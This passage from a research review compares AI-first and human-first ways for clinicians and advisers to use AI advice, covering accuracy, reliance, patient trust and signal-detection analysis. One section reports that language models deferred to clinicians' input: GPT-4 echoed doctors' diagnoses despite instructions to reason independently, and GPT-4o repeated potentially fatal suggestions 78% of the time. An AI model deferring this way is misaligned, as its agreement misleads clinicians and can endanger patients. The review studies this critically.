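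The sample is also too small to show that answering first takes no extra time. The average difference was only two seconds per image, but by the same rough calculation, the human-first flow could be anywhere from about 80 seconds faster to 85 seconds slower.

The experiment gives some evidence that an early flag influences experts, and it shows that these eight radiologists rarely revised their answers. It can't establish that the two flows are equally accurate or equally fast, or show how radiologists would behave with the patient history and several X-rays they usually have at work.

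### A language model as first or second opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the order of advice with 70 doctors in the United States, almost all in internal medicine. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they proposed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and suggested up to three next steps. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

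The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted the case into the system and could use its analysis from the beginning. In the human-first group, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The AI gave its own analysis and compared it with the doctor's, pointing out agreements and disagreements and criticising each diagnosis. Doctors in both groups could continue the conversation.

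Clinicians averaged 85% in the AI-first group and 82% in the human-first group, whose initial answers had averaged 75%. The AI alone averaged 87%. The difference between the flows was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of human-first to 7.6 in favour of AI-first. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

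AI-first doctors did score 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly (p = 0.026). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it was one of several secondary comparisons and the test appears to treat the several cases each doctor completed as independent. The researchers also randomised whole sessions of up to five doctors rather than individuals.

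Unlike the radiologists, these doctors often revised their answers. After seeing the AI's analysis, the human-first group improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 of 146 cases and made them worse in 12. Fourteen of the 43 doctors never wrote anything to the AI beyond the required input, but all 14 still changed something.

One possible reason is that the AI gave the doctors arguments. A written critique can point to a symptom the doctor overlooked. The radiologists saw only a percentage and a flag, which gave them little reason to doubt what they had seen in the X-ray. The doctors also had to submit each case again after reading the AI's analysis, which may have encouraged them to make changes.

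The doctors' attitudes hardly differed between the flows. About 96% of the AI-first group and 95% of the human-first group said they would use the tool in their daily work, and nearly everyone in both groups said it had made them more confident in their diagnoses. With approval this high, the survey had little room to detect a difference. Doctors who volunteer for a study of AI also probably like it more than their colleagues do.

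### When the doctor's answer changes the AI's

In a human-first flow, a language model can read the doctor's answer before giving its own. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view, but it didn't always do so.

They checked this afterwards by comparing 29 of the AI's analyses from each group with the initial answers of human-first doctors. All three of a doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis in 48% of the human-first cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases, where the AI had not seen those answers. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of the human-first cases and 24% of the AI-first cases. The sample covered only two of the six medical cases, but the difference in diagnoses is very large.

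An AI's agreement with a doctor is evidence that a diagnosis is right only if the AI reached it independently. A doctor who suspects a blood clot and sees the AI list the same thing may trust both her own judgment and the AI more. Neither increase is justified if the AI listed the clot because she did.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published medical cases. The versions differed in how much the models reasoned before answering. Each version analysed each case alone, then with good input from a simulated clinician, and then with misleading input that left out the correct diagnosis.

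Good input raised the rate at which the models listed the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though in some cases they may have copied it from the input. Misleading input lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points, but the drop varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro lost none. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extended reasoning, but only 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings.

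Some models also repeated dangerous suggestions. When the simulated clinician recommended a step that doctors had judged potentially fatal, GPT-4o included it 78% of the time. Telling the models that the clinician was uncertain reduced this copying and recovered much of the accuracy lost to misleading input.

A designer could avoid the problem more directly by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and showing the analysis only after the doctor has answered. The doctor would still go first, but the second opinion would be independent. The trial by Everett and colleagues tested a human-first flow in which the AI could see the doctor's answer, so its result may not hold for a flow in which the AI can't.

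### Other experiments disagree about which order is better

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) favour the AI-first flow in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*. In one study, 12 radiologists read 240 knee scans, half in each flow, with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In another, 44 cardiology residents and specialists, randomly assigned to one flow or the other, interpreted 20 heart recordings with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Clinicians in the AI-first flow were more accurate than those in the other flow, and more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone.

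In the heart study, the AI was right about all of the first five recordings, because the researchers didn't want early mistakes to put people off. This may have made the doctors more willing to accept its advice and so helped the AI-first flow. In the knee study, the radiologists used both flows, so habits from one could have affected how they used the other.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports the opposite result. Doctors made diagnoses without AI, with AI advice from the start, or with AI advice after an initial diagnosis, and thought aloud as they worked. They were most accurate when the advice came after their own diagnosis and least accurate without AI. When they diagnosed first, they also distinguished correct from incorrect advice better and benefited more from good advice that contradicted them. The researchers attribute this to more thorough processing of the case and closer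 attention to the AI's reasoning.

This result is the clearest support for cognitive forcing among clinicians, but thinking aloud may have contributed to it. Doctors who have to talk about the AI's reasons can't easily dismiss them after a glance, as some of the veterinary radiologists seem to have done.

The best order may also depend on the difficulty of the case. In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation doctors) diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos using both flows. Answering first helped with cases of medium difficulty but could make decisions worse in difficult ones. The researchers' explanation is that senior doctors see an AI that contradicts their recorded answer as a challenge to their professional identity. The AI-first flow provoked less resistance but risked over-reliance on the AI in simpler tasks.

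*Five Degrees of Separation* compares protocols in four areas of medicine and finds that none is best in all of them. The AI-first flow was the most accurate only for heart recordings, at 82%. For knee scans, X-rays and endoscopy, the most accurate protocol, at 85% to 89%, was one where the clinician never saw the AI's advice. If the clinician and the AI disagreed, a second clinician judged the case and the majority view decided it. Because this protocol also added a second clinician's judgement, hiding the AI's advice may not be what improved accuracy.

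### How clinicians compare with lay participants

No experiment has tested clinicians and lay participants in both flows on the same task. Comparisons between the two groups therefore can't separate differences between the people from differences between the tasks, AI systems and screens.

Clinicians and lay participants differ most clearly in how often they change an answer after committing to it. The veterinary radiologists changed about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's, and the dermatologists described earlier changed 11%. Lay participants changed 43.6% of such answers when matching faces, and about as many when choosing meals for people with diabetes. The two groups of clinicians seem both more committed to their own answers and more inclined to discount the AI's advice.

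But not all clinicians resist advice. The doctors using GPT-4 revised often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved about halfway from their independent estimates towards the AI's (a weight of advice of 0.51, compared with only about 0.1 for the dermatologists), and the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. The tasks were different, though. The dermatologists were deciding whether a lesion was cancer, while the pathologists were estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, and a pathologist may not mind changing an estimate from 40% to 50%.

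Wrong advice can mislead clinicians too. When the AI was wrong, the veterinary radiologists were four points less accurate in the AI-first flow, although the difference is too uncertain to rely on. It is in the same direction as in the meal experiment but opposite to the dropout experiment, in which answering first increased overreliance. No study of clinicians has clearly found that increase so far.

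Some clinicians can tell good advice from bad. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 colonoscopy videos with and without AI. Correct advice influenced them more than incorrect advice (odds ratios of 3.48 and 1.85), and with the AI they did better than they or the AI did alone. The dermatologists and the lay participants in the diabetes experiment were much less selective. The endoscopists' experiment didn't compare interaction flows, so it doesn't show whether the order of advice helped.

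Clinicians seem to take modestly longer when they assess a case before seeing the AI's advice, but the estimates are rough. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the human-first doctors took 688 seconds per case and the AI-first doctors 631, a difference that was not significant. After the researchers excluded six human-first doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and became significant. This is similar to the 19% increase among lay participants in the dropout experiment. However, excluding people from only one group can introduce bias. The veterinary radiologists showed no visible difference, perhaps partly because they spent so little time on the AI's output when it came second.

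### Expertise, accountability and real stakes

Expertise gives people something to check advice against. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which fluent explanations of wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, but not among physicians. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. The researchers attribute the doctors' resistance to clinical experience, because the students had medical knowledge but little practice.

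The same confidence can make experts ignore good advice, as it may have done among the veterinary radiologists and dermatologists. Expertise could therefore reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. An AI-first flow might help confident experts take more notice of the AI, while less experienced clinicians might need to think before seeing its advice. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* makes a similar argument for medical students, but as an untested concept. Everett and colleagues found that years of experience made no significant difference to doctors' scores.

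Clinicians can also be held legally responsible for their mistakes. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports on an experiment in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Almost 75% thought he had failed in his duty of care if he had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if he had also read it before seeing the result. The mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in both cases.

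Radiologists therefore have a legal reason to prefer the human-first flow, even if it doesn't make them more accurate. Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that practices face a likely trade-off because reading every scan twice takes longer. The experiment shows how jurors might judge radiologists, but not how the risk of a lawsuit changes radiologists' use of AI. That risk could make them reluctant to overrule an AI flag, or keen to show that they reached their own conclusion.

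Real stakes are the hardest explanation to test, because the clinicians in these experiments didn't face them. The veterinary radiologists knew that their answers wouldn't affect any animal's treatment, and the doctors using GPT-4 worked on written cases. One comparison weakly suggests that stakes matter. For critical findings, the radiologists accepted 67% of the AI's flags in the AI-first flow and 65% in the human-first flow, compared with 76% and 65% for other findings. They may have examined the critical findings carefully whatever the AI suggested. But Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their main results, and it concerns how serious a finding would be in practice rather than any real consequence of the radiologists' answers.

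## Do people affected by a decision care when the professional consulted the AI?

When people imagined an eye appointment, they trusted the diagnosis less if the doctor had looked at an AI's suggested diagnosis along with the images. They did not trust it less if the doctor gave an opinion before consulting the AI. The order had less effect on whether people said they would follow the doctor's advice.

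### Trusting an AI through the person who uses it

Patients, students and clients usually don't use the AI that a professional consults. They don't see its output and have no record of how often it is wrong. Their trust is indirect, based on their judgment of the professional, how the professional reached the decision, and the decision itself. Agreement and switch rates don't apply to them because they never choose between their own answer and the AI's. Their closest equivalent to reliance is following the advice or returning to the same professional.

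In the interviews with AI practitioners and people affected by AI-assisted decisions, Vereschak and colleagues found that other people influenced trust in these systems more than the systems' features did. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* calls this "mediated trust". In that study, 86.2% of patients trusted health care institutions, but few knew much about AI, and they trusted the doctor rather than the system.

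### Four eye appointments

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients care how a doctor uses AI. In two preregistered experiments, people in Germany read descriptions of four eye appointments and imagined being the patient. The appointments were a diabetes screening, an emergency with a detached retina, a prediction of health risks from eye images, and a glaucoma check-up. The researchers wrote the descriptions with ophthalmologists and made the doctor a stranger in each one, so that feelings about a real doctor wouldn't affect the answers.

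In the first experiment, 489 participants in three groups were given descriptions of a doctor. In the first group's description, the doctor used no AI. In the second, the doctor used descriptive AI, which highlighted features in the images but left the diagnosis to the doctor. In the third, the doctor used diagnostic AI, which also suggested a preliminary diagnosis. The descriptions never revealed what the AI had found or whether the doctor agreed with it.

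After each appointment, participants rated four things from 1 to 7. One was "uniqueness neglect", the feeling that the doctor would overlook their individual circumstances, so a lower score is better.

| First experiment | Trust in the decision | Doctor's trustworthiness | Uniqueness neglect | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.28 | 5.33 | 2.96 | 5.55 |
| Descriptive AI | 5.37 | 5.40 | 2.93 | 5.62 |
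| Diagnostic AI | 5.00 | 4.93 | 3.24 | 5.42 |

Diagnostic AI did significantly worse than descriptive AI or no AI on the first three measures. Doctors who used descriptive AI did no worse than those who used no AI. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the groups.

Participants also explained their views in writing. Several thought AI could catch things a doctor might miss, but many worried that doctors would rely on it too much, especially when stressed or in a hurry. They thought a diagnosis requires considering the whole patient, which they didn't expect an AI to do. They wanted doctors to question the AI's output, and some wanted to know more about the system. Participants also repeatedly said they wanted the AI to serve as an independent second opinion. One wanted doctors to "express their own diagnosis or assumption first and not be primed".

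Some participants asked for a human-first flow without having been offered one. The second experiment, with 570 people, tested whether this flow would make a difference. It kept the group without AI and split each kind of AI support into two flows. In the AI-first flow, the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, so the output didn't actually come before the images. In the human-first flow, the doctor gave an assessment before looking at the AI's output.

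| Second experiment | Trust in the decision | Doctor's trustworthiness | Uniqueness neglect | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.28 | 2.93 | 5.54 |
| Descriptive AI, AI-first | 5.51 | 5.51 | 2.79 | 5.89 |
| Descriptive AI, human-first | 5.54 | 5.51 | 2.89 | 5.84 |
| Diagnostic AI, AI-first | 4.87 | 4.86 | 3.46 | 5.38 |
| Diagnostic AI, human-first | 5.35 | 5.36 | 3.07 | 5.67 |

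The order made almost no difference for descriptive AI. For diagnostic AI, trust in the decision was 0.48 points higher when the doctor went first, and the difference between the two kinds of AI was no longer significant. This interaction between the kind of AI and the order was significant for the first three measures.

A gap of 0.48 points is 8% of the scale's range. By the same measure, making users think or answer first changed their average trust by 5% in the meal experiment and 2.5% in the dropout experiment. The order may therefore matter more to the people affected by a decision than to the people making it. This may be because users can judge the AI by its answers, while these participants knew little about it beyond how the doctor used it.

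When the doctor went first, using diagnostic AI no longer led to a loss of trust, and trust was not significantly different from trust in the doctor without AI. Only the doctor with descriptive AI was trusted more than the doctor without AI, and only in the second experiment.

Willingness to follow the advice varied somewhat more this time. It was significantly lower for AI-first diagnostic AI than for either version of descriptive AI. But the difference between the two diagnostic flows was not significant, and neither was the interaction (p = 0.07). Schaffernak and colleagues point out that every appointment ended with a worrying result that called for action. People may follow such advice as a precaution, even if they have doubts about how the doctor reached it. Answers were also bunched near the top of the scale, which makes differences harder to detect.

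### What did the doctor do differently?

The human-first doctor formed an opinion before consulting the AI and told the patient what it was. One participant approved of the AI "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand". A doctor who silently makes up her mind before opening the AI's report might get no credit for it, because the patient can't see the difference. A study could separate the effect of forming an opinion first from the effect of sharing it by comparing a doctor who states her first assessment with one who only mentions having made it.

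People can easily miss the order in which a doctor consulted the AI, even when they are told it. Schaffernak and colleagues excluded 108 of 850 respondents from the second experiment because they answered incorrectly when asked whether the doctor had given an assessment first. The results were much the same when everyone who had failed such checks was included, so the exclusions didn't create the effect. But patients in a real clinic may notice the order even less, because they have more on their minds.

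In contrast, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) found in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* that the kind of AI made hardly any difference. They showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for family doctors. Mentioning AI lowered ratings of the doctor's trustworthiness from 3.88 out of 5 to between 3.61 and 3.66, whether the AI was for diagnosis, treatment or paperwork. The advertisements left people to imagine how the doctor used AI, whereas the eye appointments showed the doctor still doing the work. The samples also differed in age, averaging 46 in the American study and about 25 in the German ones.

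### An AI that corrects the adviser

The eye appointments don't cover disagreements between the professional and the AI in front of the client. The course-advising experiment in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* covers one such case, in which the adviser is wrong and the AI is right. Participants played students and followed the session through screenshots and messages. They could not check the adviser's guidance themselves.

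In the conditions with a mistake, the student picked a course that broke the rules and the adviser failed to notice. The AI then caught the problem or, if there was no AI, the adviser later found it in a rule book. Every session ended with a valid schedule.

The adviser's mistake still lowered trust in the adviser on every measure, including expertise, honesty and goodwill. Without AI, average trust was 85 out of 100 when there was no mistake and 64 when there was one. Participants also rated how likely they were to use the adviser again, from 1 to 7:

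| AI's role | No mistake | Mistake, then corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.36 | 4.39 | −1.97 |
| Checked when the adviser asked | 6.10 | 4.89 | −1.21 |
| Checked automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | −0.61 |

Participants trusted the AI about as much after it had caught the adviser's mistake as when there had been no mistake to catch. They trusted the adviser less after the mistake, and they rated the adviser and AI as a pair significantly lower on two of three trust questions.

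The researchers suggest that a correction shows that the process can recover from a mistake, but also that the adviser needed correcting. Clients who can't check the advice may hold the person they are dealing with responsible for all of it. They may also see the AI's check as a routine procedure rather than a judgement that deserves trust, particularly as the AI gave no reasons or indication of its confidence. These are interpretations, because the researchers didn't ask participants who was responsible. The AI was also right every time it intervened, so participants never saw how it might fail.

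It is reasonable to lose some trust in an adviser who overlooked a rule, even if the schedule turned out fine. The table suggests that a visible AI check might soften this loss, especially if the check is automatic, but the differences between the three drops in trust were not statistically significant overall. With only 22 to 29 people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

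This suggests a risk in the human-first flow. A doctor who states a diagnosis before consulting the AI shows independence, but also makes any later correction visible. Schaffernak and colleagues found that patients like the independence, but the study's descriptions never included a correction. The advantage might therefore shrink or reverse when the AI contradicts the doctor and turns out to be right.

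### Would real patients react the same way?

*The Validity of Using Analogue Patients in Practitioner–Patient Communication Research* (van Vliet, van der Wall and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 34 studies in which "analogue patients", people who put themselves in a patient's place, watched videos of consultations. The analogue patients' views of what makes good communication largely matched those of real patients. This supports using imagined consultations, although the studies examined how doctors and nurses communicate rather than AI.

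The same review gives reasons for caution. Real patients rate their consultations much higher than observers do. In one comparison, patients gave an average of 5.8 out of 6, while people watching the recordings gave 4.0. If most real patients rate their doctor near the top of the scale, a difference between flows may be hard to find. Age also matters. In one study, students' impressions were unrelated to the satisfaction of the elderly patients they were watching. The participants in the eye experiments were mostly young people studying alongside a job, while glaucoma and diabetic eye disease are more common in older people.

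The third reason is that a video or a written description can't reproduce a long relationship with a doctor. In the focus groups described in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said that using AI wouldn't change their opinion of their own doctor. Those who had known their doctor for years relied on that experience. The order of advice may therefore matter most at a first appointment, the situation Schaffernak and colleagues described.

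Evidence about what real patients do is less direct. Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, reviewed six studies of eye screening for people with diabetes and found that patients were more likely to attend follow-up care if an AI, rather than a human grader, had assessed their images. In a randomised trial in Rwanda, 51.5% of those referred by the AI went to their appointment, compared with 39.6% of those referred by human graders. Rahmati and colleagues think this is mostly because the AI gave its results immediately, while the human graders took longer. The trial had a high drop-out rate. At most, the review suggests that convenience can outweigh any reluctance to act on an AI's assessment, but it doesn't show whether patients care when a doctor consults an AI.

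Outside medicine, researchers have more often asked whether a decision seems fair, which is related to trust but not the same. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, describes mixed results for decisions that involve both people and algorithms. In one study, such decisions seemed fairest of all in highly complex situations. In another, human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but still less fair than purely human ones. These comparisons concern who takes part in a decision, so they provide little evidence about whether the order matters.

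### Looking independent and being right

The eye experiments support the claim that a human-first flow looks more trustworthy, but not that it makes decisions more reliable. Participants never learned whether a diagnosis was correct. They assumed that a doctor who judges first is better protected against the AI's mistakes. This is reasonable, but experiments with clinicians have not consistently confirmed it.

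The mock-juror experiment separates the two claims more clearly. Jurors were more forgiving of the radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result, although the outcome was no better, so they were giving credit for the process. That radiologist also read the scan twice instead of once, so jurors may have been responding to the extra effort as much as to the order. According to AJMC (2026), it is also unknown whether a second reading would help the radiologist's case if the AI had also missed the bleed.

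The researchers behind that experiment also expect radiologists to be more accurate when they read before consulting the AI, but they did not test this. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, they think reading first should prevent anchoring and so "presumably" lead to better diagnoses.

A flow could easily satisfy patients without helping them. The veterinary radiologists who answered first, for example, rarely revised their diagnoses. A patient might be reassured to see a doctor give a diagnosis and then consult an AI, even if the doctor hardly ever changed her mind.

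## Does the flow that earns more trust also give better decisions?

The flow that earns more trust does not reliably give better decisions. In the dropout experiment, answering first raised both trust and overreliance among people who saw explanations. In the meal experiment, the designs that reduced overreliance earned slightly less trust, if anything. A flow can make people more willing to follow an AI without making them better at judging its advice, and a trust rating doesn't show whether their willingness or their judgment has changed.

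### Readiness to accept advice and skill at judging it

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying how people decide whether a faint signal is present, separates a person's willingness to accept advice from her ability to judge whether it is right. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who have to spot an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs. For someone receiving advice, the "signal" is that the advice is right. When the AI disagrees with her, right advice tends to seem more convincing than wrong advice, and she accepts any recommendation that seems convincing enough to pass a certain threshold.

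Two numbers describe her behaviour. Discrimination, written d′, measures how well she tells right advice from wrong. The response bias, written c, measures how reluctant she is to accept advice of either kind:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

Both shares cover only the cases where her first answer differed from the AI's. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means she accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The value of c is positive if she tends to reject advice and negative if she tends to accept it.

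Suppose that an adviser and an AI disagree about 100 students, and that the AI is right about 60 of them. Four advisers might respond like this:

| Adviser | d′ | c | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 0.5 | 0.6 | 38 | 8 | 46 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0 | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Ready | 0.5 | −0.6 | 12 | 25 | 37 |
| Neutral, with better discrimination | 1.5 | 0 | 14 | 9 | 23 |

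The reluctant, neutral and ready advisers judge advice equally well. A flow that turned the reluctant adviser into the ready one would remove 26 cases of underreliance and add 17 of overreliance. This reduces the total number of mistakes only because the AI is right in most of the disagreements. If it were right in 40 of the 100 disagreements, the reluctant adviser would make 37 mistakes and the ready one 46. Better discrimination between good and bad advice reduces both kinds of mistake, whether or not the AI is usually right.

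Anchoring, commitment and discounting, three of the mechanisms that might make the order of advice matter, affect how ready people are to follow the advice. Only cognitive forcing is expected to help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The definition of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis quote requires people both to make that distinction and to act on it.

Applying the formulas to the published results of three experiments from earlier sections shows how much people differ:

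| Task | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (dermatologists) | 10% | 14% | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Meals for people with diabetes (lay participants) | 42% | 46% | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Matching faces, advice after a disagreement (lay participants) | 59% | 16% | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The dermatologists and the diabetes participants differed sharply in how often they followed the AI, but they were equally poor at telling its correct advice from its incorrect advice. These figures pool everyone's decisions, which hides differences between individuals.

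Guo and colleagues' reliance loss and discrimination loss measure how much each problem reduces accuracy, while d′ and c describe the behaviour.

### Which of the two does a flow change?

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared two flows and analysed the results with signal detection theory. Twenty young adults with no radiology training searched 1,000 mammograms in each flow, 100 of which contained a cancer. Software drew a red box around 60 of the cancers, marked the wrong spot on 20 other images with cancer and marked nothing on the remaining 20. It also put a box on a quarter of the healthy images. In the AI-first flow, the boxes appeared with the mammogram. In the on-request flow, people answered first and could then ask to see the boxes, which they did for only 34% of the images.

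People caught more cancers in the AI-first flow but would also have recalled more healthy women. They missed 26% of the cancers, compared with 32% in the on-request flow, and raised false alarms on 30% of healthy images, compared with 17%. Overall d′, which here measures how well people told cancers from healthy tissue rather than right advice from wrong, did not differ between the flows, so neither made people clearly better at the task. Kunar's values for c suggest that people were more willing to report a cancer in the on-request flow. That doesn't fit these error rates, so it's hard to say how the flows affected people's threshold for reporting one.

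The human-first flow led to better decisions in a second experiment with 20 people, where the boxes always appeared after the first answer. People missed fewer cancers than in the AI-first flow and raised no more false alarms, so a shift in their readiness to report cancer can't explain the improvement. But they also looked at every mammogram twice, which might have helped even without the software. This flow may also have a drawback. Kunar cites eye-tracking research that found people searched less of the image at first when they knew the software would check it afterwards.

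In face recognition, an early answer seems to affect only the threshold at which people call two faces a match. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* reports on hundreds of volunteers who judged pairs of faces alongside a verdict of "match" or "no match". The verdict shifted their answers by a full step on the rating scale but did not reduce how well they told matching faces from different ones. The volunteers said they trusted an algorithm's verdict more than a person's, but the two influenced them about equally.

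### Letting the person and the AI answer independently

If people are poor at judging advice, a designer can avoid the need for it with an independent-judgement flow, in which a person and an AI answer without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, that answer stands, and otherwise a second person breaks the tie. For example, a university could have one adviser and one AI assess each student, and send only the students they disagree about to another adviser.

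Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this flow, which they call the "hybrid confirmation tree", with ordinary advice-taking. Using 10 existing datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, they simulated the independent flow from answers people had given without AI. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people, kept the first person's answer if it matched the AI's, and otherwise used the second person's. They then compared the results with what people had decided after receiving the AI's advice.

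Four of the datasets were medical, two on skin cancer and two on lesions in colonoscopy videos. Three were about online reviews. The others covered deepfake videos, news headlines and predictions of whether an offender would be rearrested.

People were more accurate with the independent flow than with advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The average gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The smallest gain, on beer reviews, was too small to matter. In the five datasets where Berger and colleagues could check, people at every level of skill benefited. The weakest third gained 8 points, the middle third 3.2 points and the strongest third 1.9 points.

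The gain came entirely from the 77% of cases in which the AI was right. The independent flow beat advice-taking by 10.4 points in those cases but did 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong. The difference comes from how each flow settles disagreements. In the advice-taking flow, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its advice in only 34% of cases where it was right, but rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. In the independent flow, tiebreakers, who didn't know what the AI had answered, sided with it in 71% of cases where it was right and against it in 47% of cases where it was wrong.

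In every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the first person and was right in about 21, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13. Multiplying these counts by the rates above gives the number of disputes that each approach settles correctly:

| How disagreements are settled | AI right (21 cases) | AI wrong (13 cases) | Total settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person decides after seeing the advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
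| A second person breaks the tie | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| The AI always wins | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |

The bottom row is not in the paper but follows from the same figures. On these averages, the independent flow does no better than accepting the AI's answer every time, though the AI was better than people in some datasets and worse in others. The second person changes the mix of mistakes, letting fewer wrong AI answers through but overruling more right ones.

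Judging from the average rates, people given advice had a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, meaning they were poor at telling good advice from bad and too reluctant to take advice. Berger and colleagues found that the remedy depends on the task. For fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%, so taking more advice would have been enough to match the independent flow. For book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People were already close to neutral about taking advice on this task, and only much better discrimination would have closed the gap.

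Explanations did not clearly improve either number. Across 16 sets of results in which people received some kind of explanation, the independent flow was more accurate in 11, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. All three were on the hotel reviews, where a tiebreaker was barely better than chance.

### What the simulation leaves out

Berger and colleagues did not measure reported trust, so their results can't show whether people would like the independent flow or have confidence in it. Trust would also play a different part in this flow, because the first person never sees the AI's answer and so has no recommendation to trust or distrust. The hospital or university adopting the flow has to trust the AI instead, since it accepts an answer without further checks whenever that person and the AI agree.

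A real tiebreaker might behave differently from a simulated one. The people in the datasets were judging ordinary cases, but a tiebreaker would know that the case had already caused a disagreement. She might look harder or guess what the AI had said.

The advice data also mix the AI-first and human-first flows, so the comparison doesn't test either one. In the deepfake experiment, people answered before they saw the AI's prediction, but in the experiments with beer and book reviews, they saw the prediction immediately.

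The two approaches also used different amounts of work. The independent flow needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases according to the main results, though a supplementary table lists a low of 20%, for expert endoscopists. Averaged over the 10 datasets, this flow used 1.34 people per case, which works out to about eight extra human judgements for each additional correct decision. A fairer comparison would be with an advice flow that also sent a third of its cases to a second person.

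Like the disagreement-triggered advice that Kokje and colleagues tested, the independent flow cannot catch a mistake that the person and the AI both make.

### When the AI is better alone

The accuracy of the independent flow is easy to work out if everyone's mistakes are unrelated. Let p be the chance that a person is right and a the chance that the AI is right. The final answer is correct in three situations: the first person and the AI are both right, the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees, or the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees. Adding up their chances gives:

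accuracy = p·a + p·(1 − a)·p + (1 − p)·a·p

With p = 0.70 and a = 0.77, this is 0.539 + 0.113 + 0.162, or 0.81, which is higher than the AI alone. With a = 0.95, it is 0.89, which is lower than the AI alone.

Berger and colleagues have a matching formula for advice-taking, in which h is the share of right advice that people accept after disagreeing and f is the share of wrong advice:

accuracy = p·a + p·(1 − a)·(1 − f) + (1 − p)·a·h

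The table uses their average rates, h = 0.34 and f = 0.20, for people who are right 70% of the time:

| AI alone | Person with advice | Independent flow |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 75% | 81% |
| 85% | 77% | 85% |
| 95% | 79% | 89% |

In this calculation, the AI improves by 18 points, but the people it advises improve by only four because they still reject two-thirds of the advice that would have corrected them. The calculation assumes this rejection rate stays the same, though people might listen more to a better AI.

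The independent flow passes on more of the improvement, but it eventually becomes a handicap too. It overrules the AI only when both people reject its answer. That helps as long as two people who agree with each other against the AI are more likely to be right than it is, which is true when:

a < p² / [p² + (1 − p)²]

For people who are right 70% of the time, the limit is 84%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, two such people who overrule it are wrong in 78% of cases. The limit rises to 94% for people who are right 80% of the time, and to 99% for those who are right 90% of the time. Skilled tiebreakers can therefore keep the flow useful for much longer as the AI improves. Since they see only the disputed cases, an organization could reserve its best people for this role. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, the weakest third did 17 points better than with advice when a strong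 performer broke the ties, but about a point worse when another weak performer did.

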